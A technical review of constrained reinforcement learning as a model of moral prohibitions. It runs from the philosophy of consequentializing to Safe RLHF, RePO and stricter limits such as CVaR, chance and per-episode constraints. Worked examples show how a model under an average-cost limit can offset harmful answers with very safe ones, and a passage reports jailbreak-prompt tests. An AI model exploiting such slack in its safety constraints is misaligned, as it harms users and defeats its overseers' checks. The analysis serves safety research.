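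No reward, however large, makes a policy over a positive budget permissible, so as a limit on whole policies the budget resembles a side constraint. But Portmore's test concerns acts, and by that test the budget is teleological. Whether the van may push through at one crossing depends on how much endangering people there would add to its total and on what it does elsewhere, and whether it does so depends on how much it would gain there compared with other uses of its budget. A budget of zero on the van's own acts could belong to either group because, as Portmore notes, a goal with absolute priority over all others gives the same verdicts as a side constraint and differs only in the explanation.

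Portmore takes the teleological side with a view he calls "Kantsequentialism". He starts from Kant's idea that persons command respect and derives a duty to adopt the goal of never treating anyone merely as a means. This goal usually outweighs others but has no absolute priority. On this view, someone may commit a murder if it is the only way to prevent, for example, hundreds of murders by other people or dozens of later ones of their own. His main argument is that believers in side constraints already need goals to explain why people should save lives when no constraint is at stake, and why a person who breaks even a trivial promise in order to save someone should regret it. He argues that once they accept those goals, weighting them correctly yields all the plausible verdicts and makes the constraints superfluous.

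The weights he needs are hard to write into an MDP. One murder now has to count for as much as dozens of the agent's own later murders, yet each of those will count for just as much when the agent is about to commit it. A cost function that stays the same over time weights them all equally, apart from discounting.

### What a ranking cannot reproduce

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that consequentializing has limits. He assumes that an agent $i$ chooses from a set $A$ of possible worlds, and writes $R_i(A)$ for the choices that a moral theory permits. A theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the permitted choices are always the best available. Brown shows that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

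- Agent neutrality: $R_i(A)=R_j(A)$ for any two agents, so different people facing the same choice get the same verdict.
- No moral dilemmas: $R_i(A)$ is never empty.
- Dominance: if $x$ is permitted and $y$ is wrong when both are available, then $y$ is wrong in every choice that includes $x$.

Side constraints fail the first condition. Given a choice between a world where only I violate a right and one where only you do, I must choose the world where you violate it, and you must choose the world where I do. Absolute prohibitions fail the second condition if an agent may have no way to comply. Theories that ask only for a good enough result fail the third. Suppose an outcome is acceptable when it has at least 80% of the best available well-being. An outcome of 80 is then wrong when the alternatives are 100 and 120, but permitted when they are 100 and 60.

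CMDPs also fail some of these conditions. If the cost counts only the agent's own violations, two agents facing the same options can get different verdicts. If no policy meets the budget, nothing is permitted. A budget satisfies dominance as a ranking of whole policies, since a permitted policy that earns more beats one that earns less wherever both are available. But it fails dominance when each crossing is judged separately. The van either always waits at the market crossing or always pushes through, depending on how often it can gain at the station, so the verdict on the same two options reverses.

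How damaging Brown's result is depends on what one wants from consequentialism. Brown claims only that agent-relative theories do not give everyone a single thing to maximize, not that they are incoherent. Sen and Portmore accept that each person has a different ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that James Dreier, a leading defender of consequentializing, considers theories that allow dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, implausible in the first place. People who consequentialize a theory because the result seems true need not match its every verdict. An engineer is closer to wanting an accurate stand-in for the theory, which does have to match them all.

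Critics also object that a ranking could match every verdict but offer the wrong explanation for it. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the stars as well as its rival did until the seventeenth century but explained them badly. He holds that my truthfulness is no more valuable than yours, but that each of us has a separate moral account, so your lies do not count against me if I could have prevented them only by lying myself.

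Others object that a consequentialized prohibition rests on the agent's wish for clean hands, when it should rest on what the victim is owed. Portmore replies that a reason can come from the agent's goals while those goals come from the value of the victim. In his example, you have injected Valentino with a lethal dose of slow poison, and Yasmin has poisoned Vladimir and Vasily with half as much each. You then receive enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. Someone who cared most about not being a murderer would save Valentino. Portmore's theory can require saving the two, because the goal is to avoid treating people merely as means, and you have already treated Valentino that way. This is a good reply to the charge of self-indulgence, but it applies to a CMDP only if the designer attaches the cost to the injection and counts the deaths in the reward.

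Consequentializers require verdicts to match in every possible world, but a designer usually checks only one environment. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, infinite disvalue on one's own lies. An infinite penalty makes every option that risks a lie equally bad, and a finite one enforces the ban only until the rewards change. A penalty can match the verdicts a designer checks without capturing the reason for them, much as Ptolemy's system fit the observations astronomers had without correctly explaining them. The reason behind a prohibition, that the act is off limits whatever it would achieve, matters even for a machine because it shows a designer what has to stay the same when the environment changes.

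### A budget for everything except morality

Recent work on planning puts moral considerations in the objective instead of the constraint. In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) first select the policies that do the least harm and then, among those, the ones that do the most good. Repairing a harm counts in a policy's favor, but slightly less than causing one counts against it. In their example, a policy that causes one harm ranks above one that causes two and repairs one of them. A cost budget that assigned equal and opposite costs to harm and repair would treat the two policies as the same. This agent also cannot cause harm for a trivial gain, whereas an agent with unused budget can. But it still minimizes a total, so it would commit one harm now to avoid two later.

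Putting morality first can leave an agent unable to do its job. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that manages a company's investments and donates to charity until the company is bankrupt. They therefore put a budget on non-moral cost. Among the policies whose expected cost is within the budget, their planner chooses the least morally objectionable one and uses cost only to break ties.

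In a simple case, minimizing violations while requiring a minimum reward picks from the same set of policies as a moral budget. The delivery van with a budget of 0.2 violations per run earns 6.8, and a van that minimizes violations while earning at least 6.8 also commits 0.2 per run. The two designs produce different policies when circumstances change.

| Situation | Van with a budget of 0.2 violations | Van that must earn 6.8 |
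|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.2 violations, earns 6.8 | 0.2 violations, earns 6.8 |
| Main road now earns 7 | 0.2 violations, earns 7.6 | No violations, earns 7 |
| Main road closed | 0.2 violations, earns 5.2 | 0.47 violations, earns 6.8 |

Neither an earnings target nor a moral budget forbids the van from pushing through. The van with the target stops endangering people when the job becomes easier, but endangers more than twice as many when it becomes harder. The van with the budget keeps endangering people even when the job becomes easier.

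Kolker and colleagues use a more elaborate measure than a count of violations. For each way a policy might turn out, their planner checks whether someone looking back would have grounds for regret. They would if, by some moral theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also the better choice beforehand. The policy's "non-acceptability" is the sum of these objections, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The planner searches only deterministic policies, partly because Kolker and colleagues think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. It always returns the least bad policy available, whereas Svegliato's planner returns nothing if no policy is within the tolerance.

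They tested it on a standard dilemma in which Hal has lost his insulin and may die unless he steals some from his neighbor Carla, who may then die herself. A new supply arrives in 200 minutes, and Hal makes a choice every ten. With equal concern for both lives, an absolute rule against stealing, and no budget, the planner's solution was for Hal to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.237. In another test, the moral theories were concern for Carla and the rule against stealing, each step cost 1, and the budget was 18.5. Hal stole again, but the non-acceptability was 0. The budget seems to explain the difference. Waiting for the delivery takes 20 steps, so never stealing exceeds the budget and is ruled out before the policies are compared morally. Every remaining policy involves some chance of theft, and the absolute rule doesn't favor any of them over the others.

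## What happens when language models are trained under an average-cost limit?

The moral planners in the previous section work in small, hand-written worlds. Nobody can list every forbidden answer for a language model, so developers use people's judgements to teach it what to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. An algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, while keeping it close to the starting model.

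A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer, where a complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. They therefore had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe after checking it for 14 kinds of harm. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model $R(x,y)$, which scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model $C(x,y)$.

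This makes a CMDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. Reward and cost arrive only when the answer is complete, so each answer is an episode with a single cost. An answer counts as harmful if its cost is positive and safe if its cost is negative. Part of the cost model's training treats the cost $C$ as the log-odds that an answer is harmful, so a cost of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of harm, a cost of 5 to 99.3%, and a cost of −10 to about 0.005%.

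Dai and colleagues began with a constraint on every answer:

$$C(x,y)\le0\qquad\text{for every prompt }x\text{ and every answer }y\text{ the model may give.}$$

They considered this "not straightforward using RL methods", and replaced it with a limit on the expectation over prompts and answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[C(x,y)]\le d.$$

The budget $d$ was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. All three rounds used a multiplier on cost to enforce the limit, much as PPO-Lagrangian does.

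Training reduced the share of answers that annotators judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds, and annotators also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced safety and helpfulness as well. Some of the improvement may come from new prompts that the researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers and added from the second round on. The second constraint still allows the remaining harmful answers, whereas the first would have ruled out any that the cost model could recognize.

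### How safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a budget of 0, although the second answer is unsafe. Because costs can be negative here, a very safe answer can offset an unsafe one.

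The log-odds scale makes this credit large relative to the reduction in risk. An average of −2.5 corresponds to about an 8% chance of harm, but the two answers' actual chances average about 50%. Moving a refusal from −5 to −10 lowers its chance of harm by less than one percentage point, yet it frees five units of cost, enough for another answer to go from an even chance of harm to near certainty.

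How many harmful answers can such a limit permit? Suppose no answer costs less than $-m$. Then $C+m$ is never negative, and the same inequality that turned a zero budget into a guarantee gives

$$\Pr(C\ge0)\;\le\;\frac{m+d}{m}.$$

With $m=10$ and a budget of −3, up to 70% of answers could be harmful. A model would come close to this bound if 70% of its answers cost slightly more than zero and the rest cost −10. With a budget of 0, the bound is 100%.

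How often the limit allows a language model to comply with dangerous requests also depends on what users ask. Suppose an answer to an ordinary prompt costs −8, refusing a dangerous request costs −4, and complying with one costs 12. The reward model scores complete answers higher, so the language model complies as often as it can while keeping the average cost at or below 0.

| Share of prompts that are dangerous | How often the model may comply with them | Harmful answers per 100 prompts |
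|---|---|---|
| 10% | Every time | 10 |
| 40% | Every time | 40 |
| 50% | 75% of the time | 37.5 |
| 80% | 37.5% of the time | 30 |
| 100% | 25% of the time | 25 |

Answering harmless questions about cooking lowers this model's average cost, which lets it answer some dangerous ones and stay within the budget. Even with the budget lowered to −3, the model can still comply with every dangerous request as long as such requests make up no more than 25% of prompts. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts at the start of each round, so a budget of −3 may not have required the same behavior in the second round as in the third.

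Peng and colleagues tested whether compensation happens in practice. They took Alpaca-7B, the same small open model that Dai and colleagues started from, and assembled three sets of training prompts on which its average cost was above, near or below zero. On the below-zero set, the model met the average limit before any safety training, yet nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not make it safer, as expected, since the average was already acceptable and nothing pushed the multiplier up. In the appendix, which covers five runs on each set, they report that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training.

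### Removing the credit

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with $\max(C,0)$ before averaging. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, and no other answer can bring that average down to zero. Requiring the average of these rectified costs to be zero therefore rules out unsafe answers.

RePO sorts each batch of answers by whether the cost model scores them as safe. The update uses every answer's helpfulness, and for unsafe answers it also lowers cost, with a penalty that can rise but never fall. The table compares the trained models on test prompts. Peng and colleagues used the cost model for the middle two columns. For the last column, they had GPT-4o, a larger language model, rate answers to mostly different prompts.

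| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

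The fifth row is the clearest evidence of compensation. Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost almost seven units below the limit of 0, yet 23% of the model's answers were still unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO did better on safety without making either model less helpful on average, whereas Safe RLHF made both slightly less helpful.

The comparison isn't quite a test of rectification alone, although Peng and colleagues regard it as one. They trained Llama with a learning rate two and a half times higher under RePO than under Safe RLHF, and for Alpaca they compared RePO with a model that Dai and colleagues had already released. These choices may explain some of the difference.

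RePO's proof covers only the prompts in the training data. It doesn't constrain the model's response to a new prompt, just as a zero budget doesn't constrain what the van does at a crossing it never reaches. The model may well be cautious on similar prompts too, but that has to be measured. The GPT-4o ratings suggest that the caution carries over partially. They are much lower than the cost model's ratings, though GPT-4o also rated responses lower before any training.

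If new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, a small average of rectified costs limits serious harm. For example, an average of 0.1 means that at most 10% of answers can have a cost of 1 or more. It does not limit how many answers slightly exceed the threshold.

In practice, the guarantee cannot be achieved even on the training prompts. A language model normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so its average rectified cost cannot be exactly zero if any possible answer is harmful. Peng and colleagues also capped the penalty, at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama, to keep training under control. In the objective as they state it, an answer with a cost of 0.01 loses only 0.15 at a penalty of 15, which a small gain in helpfulness can outweigh.

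### Firmer limits on the same average

A developer who trains on a sample of prompts cannot be sure that the true average cost is within the budget. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this by training the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated average cost. They then test the model on prompts held back from training and compute an upper confidence bound on its expected cost. The algorithm returns the model if the bound is within the budget and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

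At a 90% confidence level, the high-confidence method should have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose expected cost is over budget. In 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it never returned one. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so it only just supports the promised 10% limit. Chittepu and colleagues also trained one model with each method at each of five budgets from 0 down to −12. The high-confidence method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

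However, the confidence concerns the average cost. A model whose answers had a cost of −10 on half its prompts and 5 on the other half would pass a test with a budget of 0 if the sample were large enough. The guarantee also assumes that prompts in use will have the same distribution as those in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that, after release, harmful requests may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

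Another approach fixes the penalty in advance. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximize

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d,\;0\bigr),$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are average reward and average cost, and $\lambda$ stays constant. Like RePO, this takes the maximum of a cost and zero, but it does so after averaging. With a budget of 0, Peng's two answers therefore incur no penalty, because their average is −2.5. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle, since it would depend on the worst answer the model could possibly give.

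The paper proves that a large enough penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps the average cost close to or below the budget. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy exceeds the budget by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. In practice, the paper uses a moderate $\lambda$ without computing $R_{\max}$.

A fixed penalty on the excess has the weaknesses of both an ordinary budget and an ordinary fixed penalty. With a budget of 0.2 and a penalty of 15 on the excess, the agent that gains 10 from each violation violates exactly 20% of the time, because violations within the budget carry no penalty and each one beyond it brings a net loss of 5. If the gain falls to 0.01, the agent still violates 20% of the time, as it would under an ordinary budget. If the gain rises to 20, it violates every time, as it would under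 an ordinary fixed penalty.

Its experimental results are nevertheless good. Human judges compared answers to 1,172 prompts and found the new model's more harmless in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, as scored by the new cost model. But Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model as well as the penalty, and trained the new cost model partly on jailbreak examples, so the comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

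### Setting the price after training

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model's weights unchanged in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. In the main version of their method, LARA, the model generates 20 answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. They choose $\lambda$ beforehand, using 2,000 sample prompts, so that the expected cost equals the budget. The limit applies to the same average cost as in Safe RLHF.

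Their analysis adds something to the theory of multipliers. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with some weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. For each price $\lambda$ there is then exactly one best policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This removes the ties that prevented a single weighted reward from producing the 20% policy. It also means that no finite penalty weight $\lambda$ forbids any answer. Each extra unit of cost divides an answer's relative probability by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, which may be huge, but the probability never reaches zero.

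For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the price rose steeply as the budget tightened.

| Budget | Price $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.605 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 |
| −4.5 | 17.373 |
| −5 | No price is high enough |

With a cost multiplier of 0.605, the system favors an answer with a cost 10 units higher if its reward is at least 6.1 units higher. When separate reward and cost models scored the answers, LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that don't change the model's weights, though Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing the multiplier made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to rate helpfulness and harmlessness together. They also warn that the multiplier may be wrong if real prompts differ from the samples used to set it.

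### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

RAD, the method of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrains more than the average. Imagine sorting the new model's answers by cost, doing the same for the starting model's answers, and comparing the two lists position by position. RAD adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount $\kappa$:

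$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\bigl(Q_0(q)-Q_\pi(q)\bigr)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

Here $Q_0(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the costs at position $q$ in the starting model's and the new model's lists, and $w(q)$ is the weight on that position. Putting all the weight on the highest-cost answers targets the CVaR. With equal weights, the method reduces to controlling the average cost.

The formula counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose half of the starting model's answers cost −2 and half cost 2, while the new model's costs are −30 and 10. With equal weights the improvement is $0.5\times28=14$, which exceeds the $\kappa$ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, even though the worse half of the answers has become more harmful. Their proof that the weighted cost falls by at least $\kappa$ assumes that no position on the list gets worse, and they say that these deteriorations typically fade as training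 converges.

In tests on a three-billion-parameter model, 97% of answers were safe with the CVaR weighting, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before safety training. Two other weightings did worse than Safe RLHF, with 92% for equal weights and 88% for a version based on a single position. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, even though fewer of its answers were unsafe.

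On harmful requests from a different collection, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A weighting that rose more gradually towards the highest costs did better, winning 30.4% of comparisons and losing 20.7%. But RAD pools the answers to all prompts before sorting them. If the harmful answers given to one group of users went to another group instead, the list of costs would be the same, and so would the result. Chittepu and colleagues limit the distribution of harm across all answers, which is stricter than limiting average harm but still sets no limit for any particular answer.

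### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods, including RePO, use a learned cost model to classify answers as harmful. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on data from all three rounds, and it agreed with annotators' safety labels on 85.83% of test answers, so it misclassified about one in seven. Peng and colleagues did not use their cost model to score prompts from other collections because they doubted it would be accurate on them.

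Pandit and colleagues found worse errors. When a user asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock, Safe RLHF's cost model rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. It also flagged a refusal to help someone obtain government secrets, apparently because the refusal contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical". In a sample of 1,000 of Safe RLHF's answers, the cost model rated only 94 as safe, although human experts found at least 714 that were. In Peng's results, the cost model rated 91% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. The prompts differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

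Pandit and colleagues blame how the cost model learns from comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe answer as more harmful than another could push that answer's cost above zero. This objection seems weaker than their measurements, because each comparison in the training objective that Dai and colleagues give also includes both answers' safety labels. Comparisons therefore do not outnumber labels.

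This problem is more serious for the high-confidence method, because its cost model learns only from comparisons. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer to a prompt would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so they cannot determine where zero should be. The method can therefore provide 90% confidence that the average cost is below zero even if zero does not separate safe answers from harmful ones. LARA's cost models also learn from comparisons, and its budgets were set at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for another model, Qwen, to suit what each could achieve. A reader cannot tell from those numbers alone which budget permits more harm.

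Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model directly on labels of safe and unsafe, and its scores run from 0 to 1. Safe answers therefore don't get negative costs, and the average cost is closer to an estimate of the share of answers that are harmful. This model agreed with the experts much more often. But of 898 answers from their language model that it rated as safe, the experts judged 56 to be unsafe, so even a rule that blocked every answer the cost model rated as unsafe would have let those 56 through.

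## Which other constraints come closer to a prohibition, and at what price?

A limit on average cost lets the agent choose where its violations fall. Researchers have proposed several stricter limits. Suppose the delivery van passes ten busy crossings a day. On one day in twenty it runs late and gains 1 unit of reward for each crossing it pushes through. On other days it gains nothing by pushing through, so it waits. Each push incurs a cost of 1. The table shows the most pushing that each of five kinds of limit allows over 1,000 days, 50 of them late.

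| Limit | What the van may do on late days | Pushes in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 0.5 pushes a day | Push at all ten crossings every time | 500 |
| Worst tenth of days average at most 2 pushes | Push at all ten crossings on 20 days, or at four on each of the 50 | 200 |
| At most 1% of days with any push | Push at all ten crossings on 10 days | 100 |
| Never more than 2 pushes in a day | Push at two crossings every time | 100 |
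| No push at any crossing | Wait | 0 |

Each push earns 1, so the last column also shows the extra reward the van keeps. The middle column is more informative because the last one depends on the numbers chosen for the limits. The mean budget of 0.5 removes no violations here. The two limits that allow 100 pushes distribute them very differently.

### Worst episodes and bad days

CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, looks hard to constrain, because nobody knows in advance which episodes will be the worst. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give a standard form that avoids the problem. In the notation used here it is

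$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Bigl(\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\nu)_+\bigr]\Bigr).$$

An algorithm can learn the threshold $\nu$ together with the policy and apply a multiplier to the whole expression, as it would to average cost. When $\alpha=1$, the expression equals the mean cost, and as $\alpha$ shrinks toward 0, it approaches the worst cost that can occur.

If violations happen in no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, CVaR is the mean divided by $\alpha$. The van is late on 5% of days, so a CVaR limit of 2 over the worst 10% of days is equivalent to a mean budget of 0.2, and all the pushes may still fall on a few terrible days. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01 would hold the van to two pushes on every late day, but only because late days make up more than 1% of days, and anything rarer than $\alpha$ can still exceed the limit.

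Experimental results are mixed. Tightening the penalty on the tail made reward collapse in some of the navigation experiments described earlier. Sootla and colleagues set a CVaR limit to approximate certainty, but it failed on a simulated robot arm. It did better on two navigation tasks, though they warn that such a limit can still leave a significant number of runs over budget.

A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes wrong:

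$$\Pr\Bigl(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)>B\Bigr)\le\delta.$$

With $B=0$ and $\delta=0.01$, the van may push through on one day in a hundred. The constraint doesn't depend on how far a day's total exceeds $B$, so once the van has pushed through at one crossing, pushing through at the other nine that day makes no difference to whether the constraint is met.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) relate this kind of limit to an ordinary cost budget in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They want a robot to stay within a safe set of states for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an episode of $T+1$ steps, they assign a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and require the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, which keeps the probability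 of any unsafe step at or below $\delta$.

A policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the corresponding budget. A van that pushes through at all ten crossings on 1% of days meets the chance constraint, but it averages 0.1 pushes a day, ten times the budget of 0.01. Over 1,000 days, it would push through 100 times on average, while the budget allows an average of 10. So a limit on the expected total can be stricter than a limit on probability if the designer makes it small enough.

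Discounting weakens the guarantee, as it did for small budgets. By Mestres and colleagues' formula, a discount factor of 0.99 over a ten-second episode with 50 decisions a second would turn a promised 1% into about 30%. A designer can compensate by tightening the budget.

Mestres and colleagues used the cumulative version in their experiments because the direct chance constraint tended to stall learning. They suspect that its signal, which records only whether the whole episode stayed safe, was too sparse. They trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. Their method violated the limits in far fewer simulated episodes than ordinary PPO and earned similar reward. The squatting, crawling and drone policies also worked on the physical machines. On squatting, PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well once the penalty had the right weight, but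 the right weight varied widely between tasks. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the assumptions behind their proofs, including the one about the number of trial runs for each update.

### A budget for every episode

An almost-sure budget requires the total cost of an episode to stay within $d$ with probability 1, so a careful day can't make up for a reckless one. Sootla and colleagues enforce this by putting the unspent budget into the state. It starts at $z_0=d$ and changes with every step:

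$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},\qquad z_t\ge0\ \text{ at all times, with probability 1.}$$

Dividing by the discount factor $\gamma$ keeps $z$ in the same units from step to step. The paper's experiments use $\gamma=1$ for safety costs, so the update only subtracts the cost incurred. The policy can now depend on $z$ as well as on the state. In theory, the agent receives an infinite penalty as soon as $z$ falls below zero, which leaves an MDP with no separate constraint that any ordinary learning algorithm can solve.

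No algorithm can train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues substitute a finite number $n$. On a task where the agent balances a double pendulum, fewer runs went over budget when they raised $n$ from 0 to 100, but more did when they raised it to 10,000 or 100,000. They attribute this increase to numerical problems. The guarantee of staying within budget with probability 1 holds for the infinite penalty, and the trained agent only approximates it.

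The approximation was good on simple tasks. In a pendulum swing-up task, every test run of the new method stayed within the budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO all had runs that exceeded it. On the double pendulum, the older methods had learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others, which kept the average within the limit. On harder navigation tasks, the new method still exceeded the budget in a few runs, and in a few others the robot neglected its task to stay within the budget.

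Tests cannot confirm an almost-sure limit. A hundred runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%. The same difficulty affects learning. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* describes 2022 work on learning the smallest safety budget. The guarantees in that work assume that every possible event has at least some fixed probability, because otherwise a learner could sample for years without seeing the event that breaks the limit.

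Even a perfect solution gives the agent a fixed allowance of cost. If the van has waited at the first eight crossings, it still has two pushes left for the last two, so the people there are in danger because the van waited for those before them. Sootla and colleagues also tested an agent that could not see $z$. On the double pendulum, it left part of its budget unused and earned less reward. They reasonably count this as a defect, but it would be an odd defect in a prohibition, since showing the agent its remaining allowance made it incur more cost.

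### Running totals and hard computations

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes a limit on the final total from an anytime constraint, which applies to the running total after every step:

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sum_{h=1}^{t}c_h\le B\Bigr)=1\qquad\text{for every }t.$$

If costs are never negative, an anytime constraint is equivalent to a limit on the final total, since a total that has gone over the limit cannot come back down. They differ when good conduct earns credit. Suppose the van can earn a cost of $-1$ up to three times a day by pulling over for an ambulance, and the limit is 2. Under a limit on the final total, the van may push through five times in the morning and pull over three times in the afternoon. The anytime constraint rules this out, because the running total reaches 5, but it allows the van to pull over three times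 first and then push through five times. An anytime constraint therefore lets the agent offset violations with credit it has already earned, but not with credit it has yet to earn.

The planner again adds a running total $C$ to the state and works backwards from the end:

$$V_h(s,C)=\max_{a:\;C+c_h(s,a)\le B}\Bigl[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}\bigl(s',C+c_h(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The number of possible totals may double with every step, and a small example shows why no simple rule avoids this problem. Suppose an agent with a budget of 7 can commit three violations, which cost 3, 4 and 5 and gain 4, 5 and 7. An average budget lets it take them in order of gain per unit of cost, so it always commits the one that costs 5 and commits the one that costs 3 two thirds of the time. A strict budget rules this out, because committing both would cost 8. The best plan is then to commit the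 violations that cost 3 and 4 and leave out the one with the highest gain per unit of cost. Choosing the best set of violations under a strict budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding even one policy that meets several anytime constraints at once is NP-hard. Approximating the best such policy is also NP-hard, because a useful approximation would itself have to meet the constraints. One good reason engineers like expected totals is that, according to McMahan, every other common type of constraint remains this hard even if the agent may randomize.

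McMahan's algorithm relaxes the budget slightly. In a finite problem with a fixed number of constraints, it finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best permitted one and exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. No efficient algorithm can avoid this overrun unless P = NP. The algorithm gives each possible next state its own share of the remaining budget and rounds the shares to a grid. Its running time grows polynomially as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The same method gave the first efficient approximation for chance constraints.

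This difficulty is often avoidable for a moral rule. If every violation counts as 1, the van's total over ten crossings has only eleven possible values, and the recursion above solves the problem exactly. A budget of zero is easier still, because the planner just deletes the forbidden acts. The problem is hard when an agent has to fit harms of many different sizes into a positive budget.

### A limit at every step

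If the limit applies to each step separately, $c(s_t,a_t)\le b$, there is no total budget to divide among the crossings. But a positive $b$ lets the van repeat any act whose cost is within the limit. If edging forward among pedestrians has a cost of 0.3 and $b=0.5$, the van may do it at all ten crossings. If $b=0$ and every forbidden act has a positive cost, the van waits at every crossing.

The difficulty is teaching this to an agent that faces infinitely many states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, require a safety condition $h(x_t)\le0$ at every time step. They express it through the total of future violations from a starting state $x$:

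$$F^\pi(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_t)>0]\le0\qquad\text{for every possible starting state }x.$$

This is again a zero budget, but each starting state now has its own. A single multiplier penalizes violations at the same rate in every state, and Zhang and colleagues report that this usually produces a policy that is too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

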